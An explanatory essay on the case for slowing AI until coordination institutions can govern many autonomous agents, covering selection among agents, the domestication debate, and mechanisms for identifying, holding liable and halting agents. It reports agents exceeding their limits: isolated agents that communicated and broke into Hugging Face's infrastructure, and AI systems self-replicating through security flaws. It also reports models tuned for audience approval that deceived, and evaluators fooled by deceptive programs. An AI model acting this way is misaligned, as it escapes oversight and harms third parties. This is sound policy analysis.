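# Slowing AI until coordination institutions are ready for large numbers of AI agents

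## What is the case for slowing AI until coordination is in place?

Supporters of slowing AI until coordination is in place argue that rules binding every serious competitor need to be working before large numbers of autonomous AI systems compete with one another. They hold that governments and companies should therefore accept slower AI development, even though this means giving up real benefits.

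An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts in the world with little supervision. Where a chatbot drafts an email for someone to send, an agent might also send it, read the reply, book a flight and pay for it. Mistakes then have different consequences. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the examples of an agent that liquidates a portfolio or erases a filesystem. Agents can also act in groups. During an internal OpenAI test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

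Proliferation means growth in the number of agents and of the separate parties that run them, until no single party can withdraw the agents. The number of owners matters more than the number of agents, because a company can switch off a million copies on its own servers, while no single party can switch off ten thousand copies spread across the machines of ten thousand owners.

A coordination institution is a body, treaty or enforced standard that binds competitors to common rules, in this case usually across borders. It is mature once it can detect breaches, rule on them and enforce its rulings. Detection depends on verification, which is how the parties check that the others are keeping the agreement.

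A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast AI capabilities grow or reach users. One form is a pause, which temporarily stops a defined class of development or deployment. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* recounts that a 2023 open letter, signed by Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among others, asked for a six-month pause on frontier models, the most capable of their day. Another form, pacing, lets development continue with limits or waiting periods between steps. For instance, developers might train each larger model only after outsiders had reviewed the last one.

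### The six premises

The argument has six premises.

1. Competition among many AI agents selects for what spreads, whatever people want.
2. Only coordination that covers all serious competitors can hold this selection back.
3. Such coordination is far harder to impose once agents have spread.
4. At the present pace of AI development, institutions will not be ready in time.
5. A slowdown would let them become ready.
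6. The gain exceeds the cost of the slowdown.

In the first premise, "selection" means that variants that copy or spread more become a larger share of a population, whether or not anyone intends it. If firms keep the sales agents that close deals and drop the ones that volunteer awkward facts about the product, evasive agents become common, even if every firm would prefer a market of candid ones.

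The conclusion depends on all six premises. If the first is wrong and competition rewards agents that people can trust, institutions have nothing to hold back, at least on this ground. If the second is wrong, a careful majority of countries could contain the problem without waiting for the rest. If the third is wrong, governments can let agents spread, learn from the trouble they cause and regulate afterwards. If the fourth is wrong, the institutions will be ready in time without a slowdown. If the fifth is wrong, the result is worse, because the world goes through the delay and still has the same weak institutions. Even if the first five are true, a slowdown could do more harm than good, because it also postpones the technology's benefits.

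An argument with six premises limits how confident anyone can be in its conclusion. Someone who gives each premise an 80% probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 26%. At 90% each, the conclusion gets 53%. Supporters can reply by treating the sixth premise as a bet. At 80% each, the first five premises have about a one-in-three chance of all being true, and if the loss they describe is vast and permanent, those odds may justify a large sacrifice. But the argument then depends mostly on how one estimates the downsides and benefits.

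### Origins

The first two premises go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) argues against the belief that evolution, whether biological or technological, will keep leading somewhere good. It focuses on "uploads", human minds running as software, which could copy themselves almost instantly. In one scenario, uploads hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules because those who do so are more productive, until a complex economy contains nobody who is conscious. In another, the workers stay conscious but give up humour, love and play, which no longer give them an economic advantage. Bostrom claims only that undirected evolution will lead to such forms of life if the future rewards them, and he sees no strong reason to assume that it will or that it won't.

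He then considers two remedies. The first is to stop unwanted variants from arising. Perfect copying would prevent random mutation, but learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules would still produce surprises. Worse, if some individuals in the starting population already wanted to multiply, they "would then proliferate and eventually dominate". This argument is an early form of the third premise.

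The other remedy is to change incentives through taxes, subsidies and some bans, so that the kinds of life people value can compete. A single country cannot do this for long, because if it taxes the efficient but empty forms of work, a rival that does not will outgrow it, and selection will resume among countries. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government would qualify, but so would a stable alliance of leading powers or a widely shared moral code that provided for its own enforcement.

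None of this is a case for delay. Bostrom leaves present-day policy as "a separate question" and warns that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. One passage also counts against the stronger readings of the third premise. He imagines a general struggle for resources in which coalitions form, some of the agents he values successfully bargain for a place on the winning side, and a lasting order follows. On his account, then, coordination can come after competing agents have spread, though by a "costly and risky detour".

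In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the evolutionary reasoning to AI agents and urged companies and nations to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure that drives this evolution. His proposal is also a call to coordinate, and it does not include waiting until coordination works.

Katja Grace had supplied much of the missing step a few months earlier. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people who feared AI were willing to attempt heroic technical feats but dismissed slowing down as hopeless. She counted several things as slowing down, including shifting effort from riskier to safer work and halting some categories of research until researchers could be confident of their safety. Her reasons for valuing even a year or two of delay bear directly on institutions. More time allows more policy work. Relations between states change often, so anyone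 who thinks the main obstacle is a failure to coordinate with a particular rival should want more chances for that to change. Public opinion can also turn quickly, so one year gained may lead to others. These reasons outline the fifth premise, but Grace did not argue from selection or tie the length of the delay to the readiness of any institution. She guessed that near-term efforts to slow AI were a good idea, but said she could go either way.

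Grace also questions the second premise in her essay. She used a simple game to test the common assumption that AI developers are in an arms race that each must join. Two players each decide whether to build, and a player who builds gives up one unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's ten units, but building may also destroy everything, in which case both lose ten. The table shows what one player can expect.

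| Chance that building destroys everything | Build, rival refrains | Refrain, rival refrains | Build, rival builds | Refrain, rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 |

If there is no risk of destruction, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, and if destruction is certain, refraining is. At 50% the best move is to copy the rival, and with these payoffs this holds for any risk between 45% and 90%. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, but the structure still matters, because players in the middle row have no standing temptation to cheat and each needs good evidence that the other has refrained. So the strength a coordination institution needs depends partly on how dangerous the competitors believe their own products to be. The harm in the first premise looks much more like the top row,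 where only enforcement helps, because it is gradual and falls on everybody, while the profit from a more aggressive agent goes to its owner at once.

### Time for institutions and time for alignment research

Most talk of buying time is instead about time for alignment research, the technical work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. The two cases are easy to confuse, and many people hold both, but they imply different conditions for ending the slowdown.

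If any developer could build an agent that faithfully did what its owner asked, the alignment case for delaying AI would no longer apply, but the institutional case still would. Some developers might not bother to build such agents, and owners under competitive pressure could tell faithful agents to cut corners.

The alignment and coordination arguments for slowing AI also support different kinds of slowdown. A ban on training models more capable than today's best would give alignment researchers time to work, even if firms kept selling agents built on existing models to anyone. It would do little for coordination, because the number of agents and owners would keep rising during the ban. The two arguments also differ on timing. Grace records the argument that safety research is most useful on systems close to the dangerous ones, so a developer who can delay only for a limited time should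 do so late. But coordination institutions have to be working before agents spread, so the delay that helps them has to come early.

### The institutional case in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the leading AI companies were making parts of this case themselves. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described how much of its own research the company had already handed over to AI. They reported that the length of tasks that AI models can reliably complete had been doubling roughly every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing frontier development, so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up.

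Most of what they wrote about institutions concerns the second and fourth premises. A pause by one laboratory would do little more than change who is in front. A meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped, which would be difficult because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Comparable arms control regimes took decades to build; "We don't have that long," they wrote. Anthropic added that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, which is how a player in the middle row of Grace's table would behave. Of all these texts, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, comes closest to the worry about proliferation. It welcomed the warning but argued that Anthropic had understated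 how hard control would be, and it raised the prospect of AI that copies itself to computers around the world.

OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist followed on 8 June with *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki 2026). They wrote that there should ultimately be an international organisation able to coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", because the incentives of commercial and national competition are hard to escape. But one of the company's three main goals in the same memo is a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person at any mental task) for everyone on Earth. They see wide distribution as a safeguard because it keeps power from concentrating, and they compare AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial as societies built traffic laws, licences and crash tests around it. They come close to denying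 the third premise. Altman next proposed, in an op-ed, a forum that would give the technology to countries and companies willing to follow its rules, making access the reward for joining (summarised in SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2 July 2026).

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as well as Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The blogger thezvi reprinted the letter with 1,224 names in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and relayed a rough count, according to which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signatories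 were a small minority at each of these three companies, but senior people were heavily represented among them.

The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set a common pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the first point in its headline. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and thezvi thought that this and the choice of "pace" over "pause" allowed so many to sign. They said they feared that automated AI research would outrun human understanding and control, but did not mention selection among agents. The closest any signatory came was a comment by Jason Wolfe of OpenAI about selection among developers, in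 which competitive pressure rewards whichever company or country will move fastest and accept the most risk.

The companies' complaint has outside support on the fourth premise, at least. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements for stopping a system in only seven. None of them fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when operation might resume. Pachocki himself argued in September that neither the industry nor governments were ready for the risks ahead (Fortune, 2026). However, both describe the situation in 2026, and the premise is also a prediction that the gap will last until agents have spread too widely to be recalled.

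More detailed plans were circulating by then, including the scenario "AI 2040: Plan A" and a pacing plan that Amodei published in September. The employees who signed the letter want the institutions built first, so that a slowdown is possible if the world ever needs one, whereas the fifth premise of the six-premise argument requires the slowdown to come first, so that the institutions have time to mature.

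## Would competition among AI agents favour harmful traits?

The premise that competition selects for whatever spreads comes from evolutionary biology, but it does not depend on genes or on living things. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied them to AI:

- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
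- **Retention:** later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

AI agents easily meet all three conditions. Firms adapt agents to different jobs and give them different goals and restrictions, so the agents vary. Developers build each version on the last, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse datasets and designs that worked before. Customers keep some agents and drop others, and competitors imitate the ones that sell.

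### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose that 1% of the agents doing some job are evasive, and that evasiveness makes them spread 5% faster per generation than candid agents. The odds that a randomly chosen agent is evasive start at 1 to 99 and multiply by 1.05 each generation. They become even after n generations, where 1.05ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94. The table shows how the time to reach even odds varies with the size of the advantage and the length of a generation.

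| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to half | If a generation is a week | If a generation is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 9 years | 462 years |
| 5% | 94 | under 2 years | 94 years |
| 20% | 25 | 6 months | 25 years |

The starting share matters much less. With a 5% advantage, a variant that starts at 0.01% of the population needs about 189 generations to reach half, only twice as many as one that starts at 1%.

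A generation has no obvious definition for AI agents. Developers release new flagship models months apart, but a user can copy an agent's instructions and edit them in minutes. Hendrycks expects AI systems to eventually modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

The example also leaves out anything people do in response. The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, has a place for that. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it before building a model of his own. In words, it reads:

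*change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with relative fitness + average change in the trait from parent to offspring*

The covariance is positive when agents with more of the trait spread faster. The last term covers changes in the trait between one version and the next, including those caused by retraining. Suppose developers turn 3% of the evasive agents into candid ones in each generation. With the same 5% advantage, evasive agents then level off at 37% of the population. If developers convert 5%, the evasive agents die out. Correction can therefore work even when it is far from perfect, as long as it more than offsets the advantage, though developers can only correct evasiveness that they notice.

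### Hendrycks's case for selfish agents

Lewontin's conditions do not determine which traits selection will favour. Hendrycks concludes that selection could be dangerous because he also argues that it tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development.

He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill other males' cubs because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, so a gene for kindness towards all cubs would not last long.

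He expects selection to dominate because competition weakens human control. He imagines companies that give their agents restrictions such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company replaces this with "don't get caught breaking the law", and its agent does better because it has more options. Managers check the agents' work at first but stop after months without an error. Later they hand over bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, because companies that hold back lose to their competitors.

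Natural selection generally favours selfishness, but animals do help relatives, who share many of their genes, and others who are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that such mechanisms would protect people from AI agents that surpass them, because those agents would eventually stop depending on humans. He accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition and thwart selection. The second premise of the case for delay builds on this possibility.

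The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions. Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The traits that worry Hendrycks are typical of blind selection, in which nobody decides who reproduces. He shows that AI meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but his conclusions hold only for blind selection.

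Boudry and Friederich also argue that the biological model fits AI poorly because developers borrow freely from one another and redesign systems in large leaps. This objection is weaker, because a company that copies a rival's evasive sales technique spreads it as surely as reproduction would.

### Breeder selection and ecosystem selection

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, describes two scenarios. In breeder selection, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In ecosystem selection, success depends on open competition that nobody directs, and human control erodes.

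Breeder selection is technically easy, since it takes a way to produce variants, a way to score them, and someone to copy the winners. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several examples from the paper. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve the written instructions people give language models. AutoML-Zero started with basic mathematical operations and rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

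The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and keeps the result if it does well on coding tests. New versions can be better at writing code, so the process can improve itself. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still selective breeding, because designers chose the tests that decide which agents have descendants. His argument is stronger here, since an agent that was good at spreading but failed those tests would not be kept.

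Ecosystem selection is harder to set up. Agents have to copy themselves without anyone approving each copy, the copies have to inherit changes, and they have to compete for something scarce, such as computing time. The biologist Tom Ray created these conditions on a small scale more than thirty years ago in Tierra, a digital world where short programs with no set goal copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved that used a neighbour's code to copy themselves. Hosts became resistant, and other programs then exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also evolved, until programs that exploited their cooperation invaded them. Tierra is the clearest evidence that ecosystem selection produces harmful traits, even in programs without intelligence. But its programs ran in a sealed world where selection favoured only success at copying.

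In their April paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry acknowledged that AI did not yet meet the conditions for an ecosystem. People still maintained the systems, deployment policies limited open-ended evolution, and known agents could not fully replicate themselves. They also thought breeder selection was less likely to end in catastrophe.

A letter to the same journal tried to turn the distinction into something regulators could check. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing five properties of an agent system:

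1. It can replicate or create new instances by itself.
2. Its instructions, memories, tools or other modifications persist and can be inherited.
3. It has ways of varying, such as rewriting its code or merging with other models.
4. Something selects among the variants, for instance benchmarks, sales or success at evading controls.
5. It has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computing or robots.

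A commercial agent that keeps a memory, edits its own tools, competes for subscribers and uses a browser already has four of these, and arguably the fifth if it can start helper agents. The list would therefore flag many ordinary products. It also mixes the two kinds of selection, because breeders usually choose by sales and benchmarks. Self-replication is the most useful item for telling the two kinds apart, provided that inspectors also ask whether a person has to approve each copy.

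### Is AI still under human control?

Biologists commonly call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich apply this test to AI and conclude that it is domesticated. Developers decide which systems to train, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not come from GPT-4 copying itself. Developers can also be expected to weed out systems that seem deceitful or power-seeking. But the two philosophers stress that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. Some breeders want fighting dogs, and an army could select the most lethal AI systems while keeping full control of their reproduction.

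Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers selected for milk or larger fruit, which did nothing to help animals or plants escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that developers select for cognitive ability, which may erode the advantage that lets people stay in charge. Boudry answers that chess programs play far better than grandmasters and are no harder to control. His example shows that ability can grow without any drive to escape, but it is less reassuring about agents, because a chess program can only move pieces, while an agent may have passwords, money and internet access.

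The two sides also disagree about open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, copy and run. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that when many users and competitors can easily copy and modify a model, the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry counters that selection by many separate breeders is still breeding. Medieval farmers, for example, developed crop varieties through countless separate decisions, with no central programme. He adds that a wide range of tastes should make AI less likely to converge on one dangerous type, just as dog breeders have produced very different dogs.

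Darwin's category of "unconscious selection" fits this case better than either side's label. As Boudry and Friederich recount, he placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. People who simply keep the animals they like best will change a breed over time without meaning to. Buyers of AI agents do much the same, choosing every copy without deciding what the whole population becomes. Although buyers' tastes differ, the companies that sell agents all want to make money, so any trait that raises sales in most markets could spread through all of them.

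Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect anything short of complete control to favour AI systems that can get around it, just as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. In the earlier example, developers who retrain only the obviously evasive agents would leave the subtly evasive ones to take over. Boudry accepts this reasoning for AI systems that reproduce on their own, but thinks the outcome would be a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

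In July 2026 PNAS published *Domesticated, not feral*, a short version of Boudry's case, alongside a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called their assessment of how close it is "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they responded that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge increasingly complex systems only by their outward behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

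They also cited two recent studies of self-replication. In one, AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting security flaws in the host computers. If these results hold outside the laboratory, they remove one of the obstacles named in April. Copying alone is not evolution, however, and Müller and colleagues do not claim that it is. Selection requires differences between copies, which is why Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. An AI system can also escape without evolving, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did the same month.

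In a further reply, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry points out that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits, and for thousands of years knew nothing of genetics. He also questions whether language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth benefits from misleading wing markings because they help its genes spread. He thinks a language model merely imitates the deception in human writing, and that its future copies do not depend on whether the deception works.

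Both sides think that AI systems that copy themselves and compete without supervision would be dangerous, and both want to ban releasing self-replicating agents. Boudry thinks it plausible that some will eventually escape, through an accident or a malicious act. But he disputes that current methods are bringing this close, and that an escape would be the end of the world.

### Can breeders select for deception by accident?

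If ordinary breeding can spread harmful traits that the breeders never wanted, the case for delay does not depend on agents copying themselves. Boudry and Friederich consider whether this could happen if an AI system understood how people were selecting it and hid its selfish motives. They find this argument nearly circular, because a system that hides selfish motives must already have them. They add that the deception would count as Darwinian only if it built up over many generations without designers responding effectively.

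Harris's model avoids the circularity. AI programs in the model design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. The programs form a branching tree because a new design can differ greatly from its parent and never returns to an earlier form.

Harris shows that even in this setting, fitness could fall towards zero. A program might score well and still design poor successors, so long-run success depends on whether a whole line of descendants can keep producing good designers. Harris then shows that the population converges on the highest fitness it can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself.

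The result matters when evaluators can be fooled. Suppose two programs each earn eight points for real ability, and one earns two more by misleading its evaluators. If the points are added together, people will give the deceptive program more computing power, and over time the population will become both capable and deceptive. This can happen even if neither program starts with a selfish motive. It answers Boudry's demand for a feedback loop, because the number of copies here depends on whether the deception succeeds.

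But the people in Harris's model never change their scoring rule, while real developers can revise their tests after catching a deceptive system. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems. It shows that breeder selection can produce deception when the judges keep making the same mistake, but it does not estimate how often they will. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than on human judgement. That could work for training a model to write faster code, but it is harder to apply to a market, where agents succeed because customers like them.

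An experiment published the year before resembled a market more closely. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, each with a different personality and all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them and gave their reasons.

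El and Zou tuned the models in two ways. In the simpler method, they trained a model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. They tested the tuned models on new items and used another model, GPT-4o, to look for harmful content. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after tuning with text feedback.

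| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

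Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation rate on social media, which fell by 29%. In one pitch, a tuned model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In a post about a bombing, another tuned model gave the death toll as 80 when the article reported at least 78.

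The increases are mostly small in absolute terms. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing that El and Zou report in their abstract is from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. The abstract pairs it with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different tuning methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

It is also unclear how much the audience rewarded dishonesty. When El and Zou tuned Qwen for sales with the simpler method, its win rate changed by only 0.08 percentage points, while misrepresentation rose by 57%. On social media, Llama won more often after tuning while spreading less disinformation. Some of the harm may therefore be a side effect of the tuning itself. Tuning the models on randomly chosen messages would help separate the two explanations.

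El and Zou tested one result on real people, who compared product descriptions Llama wrote before and after it was trained on text feedback. People preferred the tuned model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, which is very unlikely to be chance. Dishonesty explains little of that lead. Only 2.6% of the tuned model's descriptions misrepresented the product in the main test, so even if all of those had won, they would account for about 1.3 of the 6.2 points above an even split. A seller could discard the false descriptions and keep most of the benefit. The incentive to lie in this experiment is therefore weak enough that a modest penalty could reverse it, if someone catches the lies.

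This was breeder selection, since the audience supplied the criterion and the researchers did the copying. It was also a single round of choosing between messages from one model, so it cannot show whether the harm would build up over many generations of rival agents. Contact among agents also does not always make them worse. El and Zou cite earlier simulations of cultural evolution in which repeated interaction between language models led to cooperation and social norms.

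### Is market competition enough?

Competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, where passengers care about safety and airlines suffer when they neglect it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became much safer, although early critics expected competition to erode its standards. Boudry makes a similar claim about AI, arguing that laboratories retrain models that behave badly and that newer models score better on alignment tests.

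Boudry and Friederich attribute these examples to regulation and liability laws as well as consumer demand, so the examples do not show what a market does by itself. They also acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and is so opaque. Air travel also differs from many markets for AI agents in that a crash kills the airline's own customers and makes the news. A customer misled by a sales agent may never find out, and a false campaign statement harms people who had no part in choosing the agent. El and Zou observe that the public usually bears such harms, while the organisation that deployed the system escapes them unless a court finds it liable.

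Competition should therefore reduce the failures that owners notice and are harmed by, such as an agent deleting its owner's files. It should do much less about agents that mislead customers or shift harm onto outsiders, and it may reward them. Market competition alone seems enough to spread these traits, although the experimental evidence so far comes from small models and shows modest effects. The evidence doesn't show that a market will produce agents that seek power or resist being switched off. That would require people to keep rewarding such traits without noticing them, or agents to start reproducing without human involvement.

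The first premise is therefore well supported only in a narrower form than its supporters claim. As long as people do the copying, the agents that spread are the ones their buyers and owners want, rather than the ones people in general want, and these can still be bad for everyone else. Governments can change this with the familiar tool of fines. Fining companies whose sales agents lie makes honest agents more profitable, but agents that copy themselves may have no owner to fine.

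## What must institutions do, and why before agents spread?

A fine for dishonest sales agents needs a lot behind it. Somebody has to notice the lie, find out whose agent told it and establish that the owner is responsible. If the agent is still running, somebody also has to be able to stop it, perhaps on a server in another country. A mature institution would therefore perform six functions:

1. Identify agents and whoever answers for them.
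2. Limit agents' ability to copy themselves.
3. Settle who is liable for the harm they do.
4. Collect reports of incidents.
5. Order a running agent to halt.
6. Enforce these rules across borders.

Supporters of delay argue that these functions must cover every serious competitor and be working before agents spread. But several can achieve much of their purpose without worldwide coverage, and some are hard to design until agents are in use.

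### What each function involves

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare identification with car licence plates, which let the authorities trace a car to a driver. Their version has three parts. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can face legal action. Certification attaches verifiable claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID uniquely identifies one running copy and can include the identity and certification information. If an agent splits a harmful job among helpers, IDs can link the helpers back to it.

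A trusted intermediary could hold the name of an agent's owner and release it when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations, so the people the agent deals with would not need to see it. Still, Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and they do not think identity binding suits every use.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace unregistered agents. An investigator exposes the agent to a distinctive piece of text (a canary), and the company that supplies the agent searches its records for that text. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when the owner was not trying to hide. For owners who are trying to hide, the investigator uses a canary whose signal lies in its meaning rather than its wording, so an agent that filters it out also does its own task worse. The method does not work for an open-weight model running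 on its owner's computer, because there is no supplier with records to search.

Rana and Singh propose limits on self-copying. Agents would not be allowed to acquire cloud computing by themselves or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its issuer could revoke, and developers would keep records of the instructions, memories and merged models it came from. Cloud companies could enforce part of this by refusing customers who cannot name a responsible person, though that would not stop an agent that breaks into other people's servers.

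*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) identifies two gaps in liability. The first is that nobody may be liable for a harm that neither the developer nor the user intended or should have expected. Courts often hold people liable for failing to take reasonable care, but there is little case law on what developers and users should expect from an agent. The second gap appears when several owners' agents cause one harm together. Joint and several liability already offers a way to handle such cases, because it lets a victim recover the whole sum from any one of those responsible.

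Companies have good reasons to build some of this themselves, such as protocols that make agents more useful. But Hammond and colleagues expect them to do too little about incident reporting, which can embarrass the company that reports. California requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident within fifteen days, and from January 2027 New York will require it within 72 hours. Both laws require disclosure within a day if death or serious injury is imminent. As Perez points out, though, neither law specifies what the office that receives a report should do with it, so these reporting systems are not yet mature.

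Stopping an agent is harder than the term "kill switch" suggests. Perez lists six places where an agent can be interrupted: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Suppose an agent is placing fraudulent orders. If the model's provider cuts off access, instructions the agent has already issued may still go through. If the owner blocks one tool, the agent may try another. If a cloud company shuts down the server running the agent's program, the program can start again elsewhere. None of these steps reverses a payment that has already been sent.

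Different firms control these places, and no law in force covers the servers, chips or power supply. Only three of the laws Perez surveyed, those of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. The EU law leaves the decision to stop a system to the companies using it and the people they appoint to oversee it, and gives no public authority access to the stop button. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but Congress had not passed it when Perez wrote in October.

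Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 632 incidents, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. For autonomous systems, however, technology was missing in 30 cases out of 35. If that holds for AI agents, a law passed after they spread would not be enough, because the means of stopping them has to be built into the product. The evidence is limited, though, since only six of the 30 cases involved software agents and most of the rest involved vehicles or robots.

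A legal power also needs someone willing and able to use it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) define a person as having control if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did, and if they have something to lose by failing to act. They would not count a power to stop a system as real until someone had used it or tested it under independent observation. By this standard, an emergency law that nobody has rehearsed is not yet a mature institution.

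### Which functions need global reach?

One state can supply part of every function, but the part it cannot supply varies a good deal.

| Function | What one state can do | What needs other states |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Require IDs from agents that use its banks, shops and public services | Tracing owners abroad |
| Limits on self-copying | Bind developers and cloud companies on its territory | Closing off servers elsewhere |
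| Liability | Let victims sue owners who have assets in the country | Collecting from owners who have none there |
| Incident reporting | Gather reports and act on them | Spotting an agent that does a little harm in many countries |
| Authority to halt | Give orders to companies under its law | Stopping the parts that run abroad |
| Cross-border enforcement | Shut a foreign owner out of its market | Punishing an owner who does not need that market |

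A state with a large market has more influence than the second premise suggests. Agents that sell things need payment services and online platforms. If these refuse agents without a recognised ID, foreign owners must get one or lose their customers. Web browsers similarly warn users about sites without a secure connection, and Chan and colleagues suggest the same approach for agents that lack safeguards.

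One state's order can take effect worldwide. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Global access to the public model did not return until 1 July. The government used export controls because no American AI law gave it the power to halt a system. The order worked because a single company within the government's reach ran both models.

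Nobody could give such an order about Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus firms, internet providers and the organisations that manage domain names worked together to contain it. One participant later recalled that the group could not force its members to do anything, because they would have left. Perez uses the case to show how precarious voluntary cooperation is. An agent that copied itself between hacked computers would pose much the same problem, and a country that did nothing about it could give it a place to keep running.

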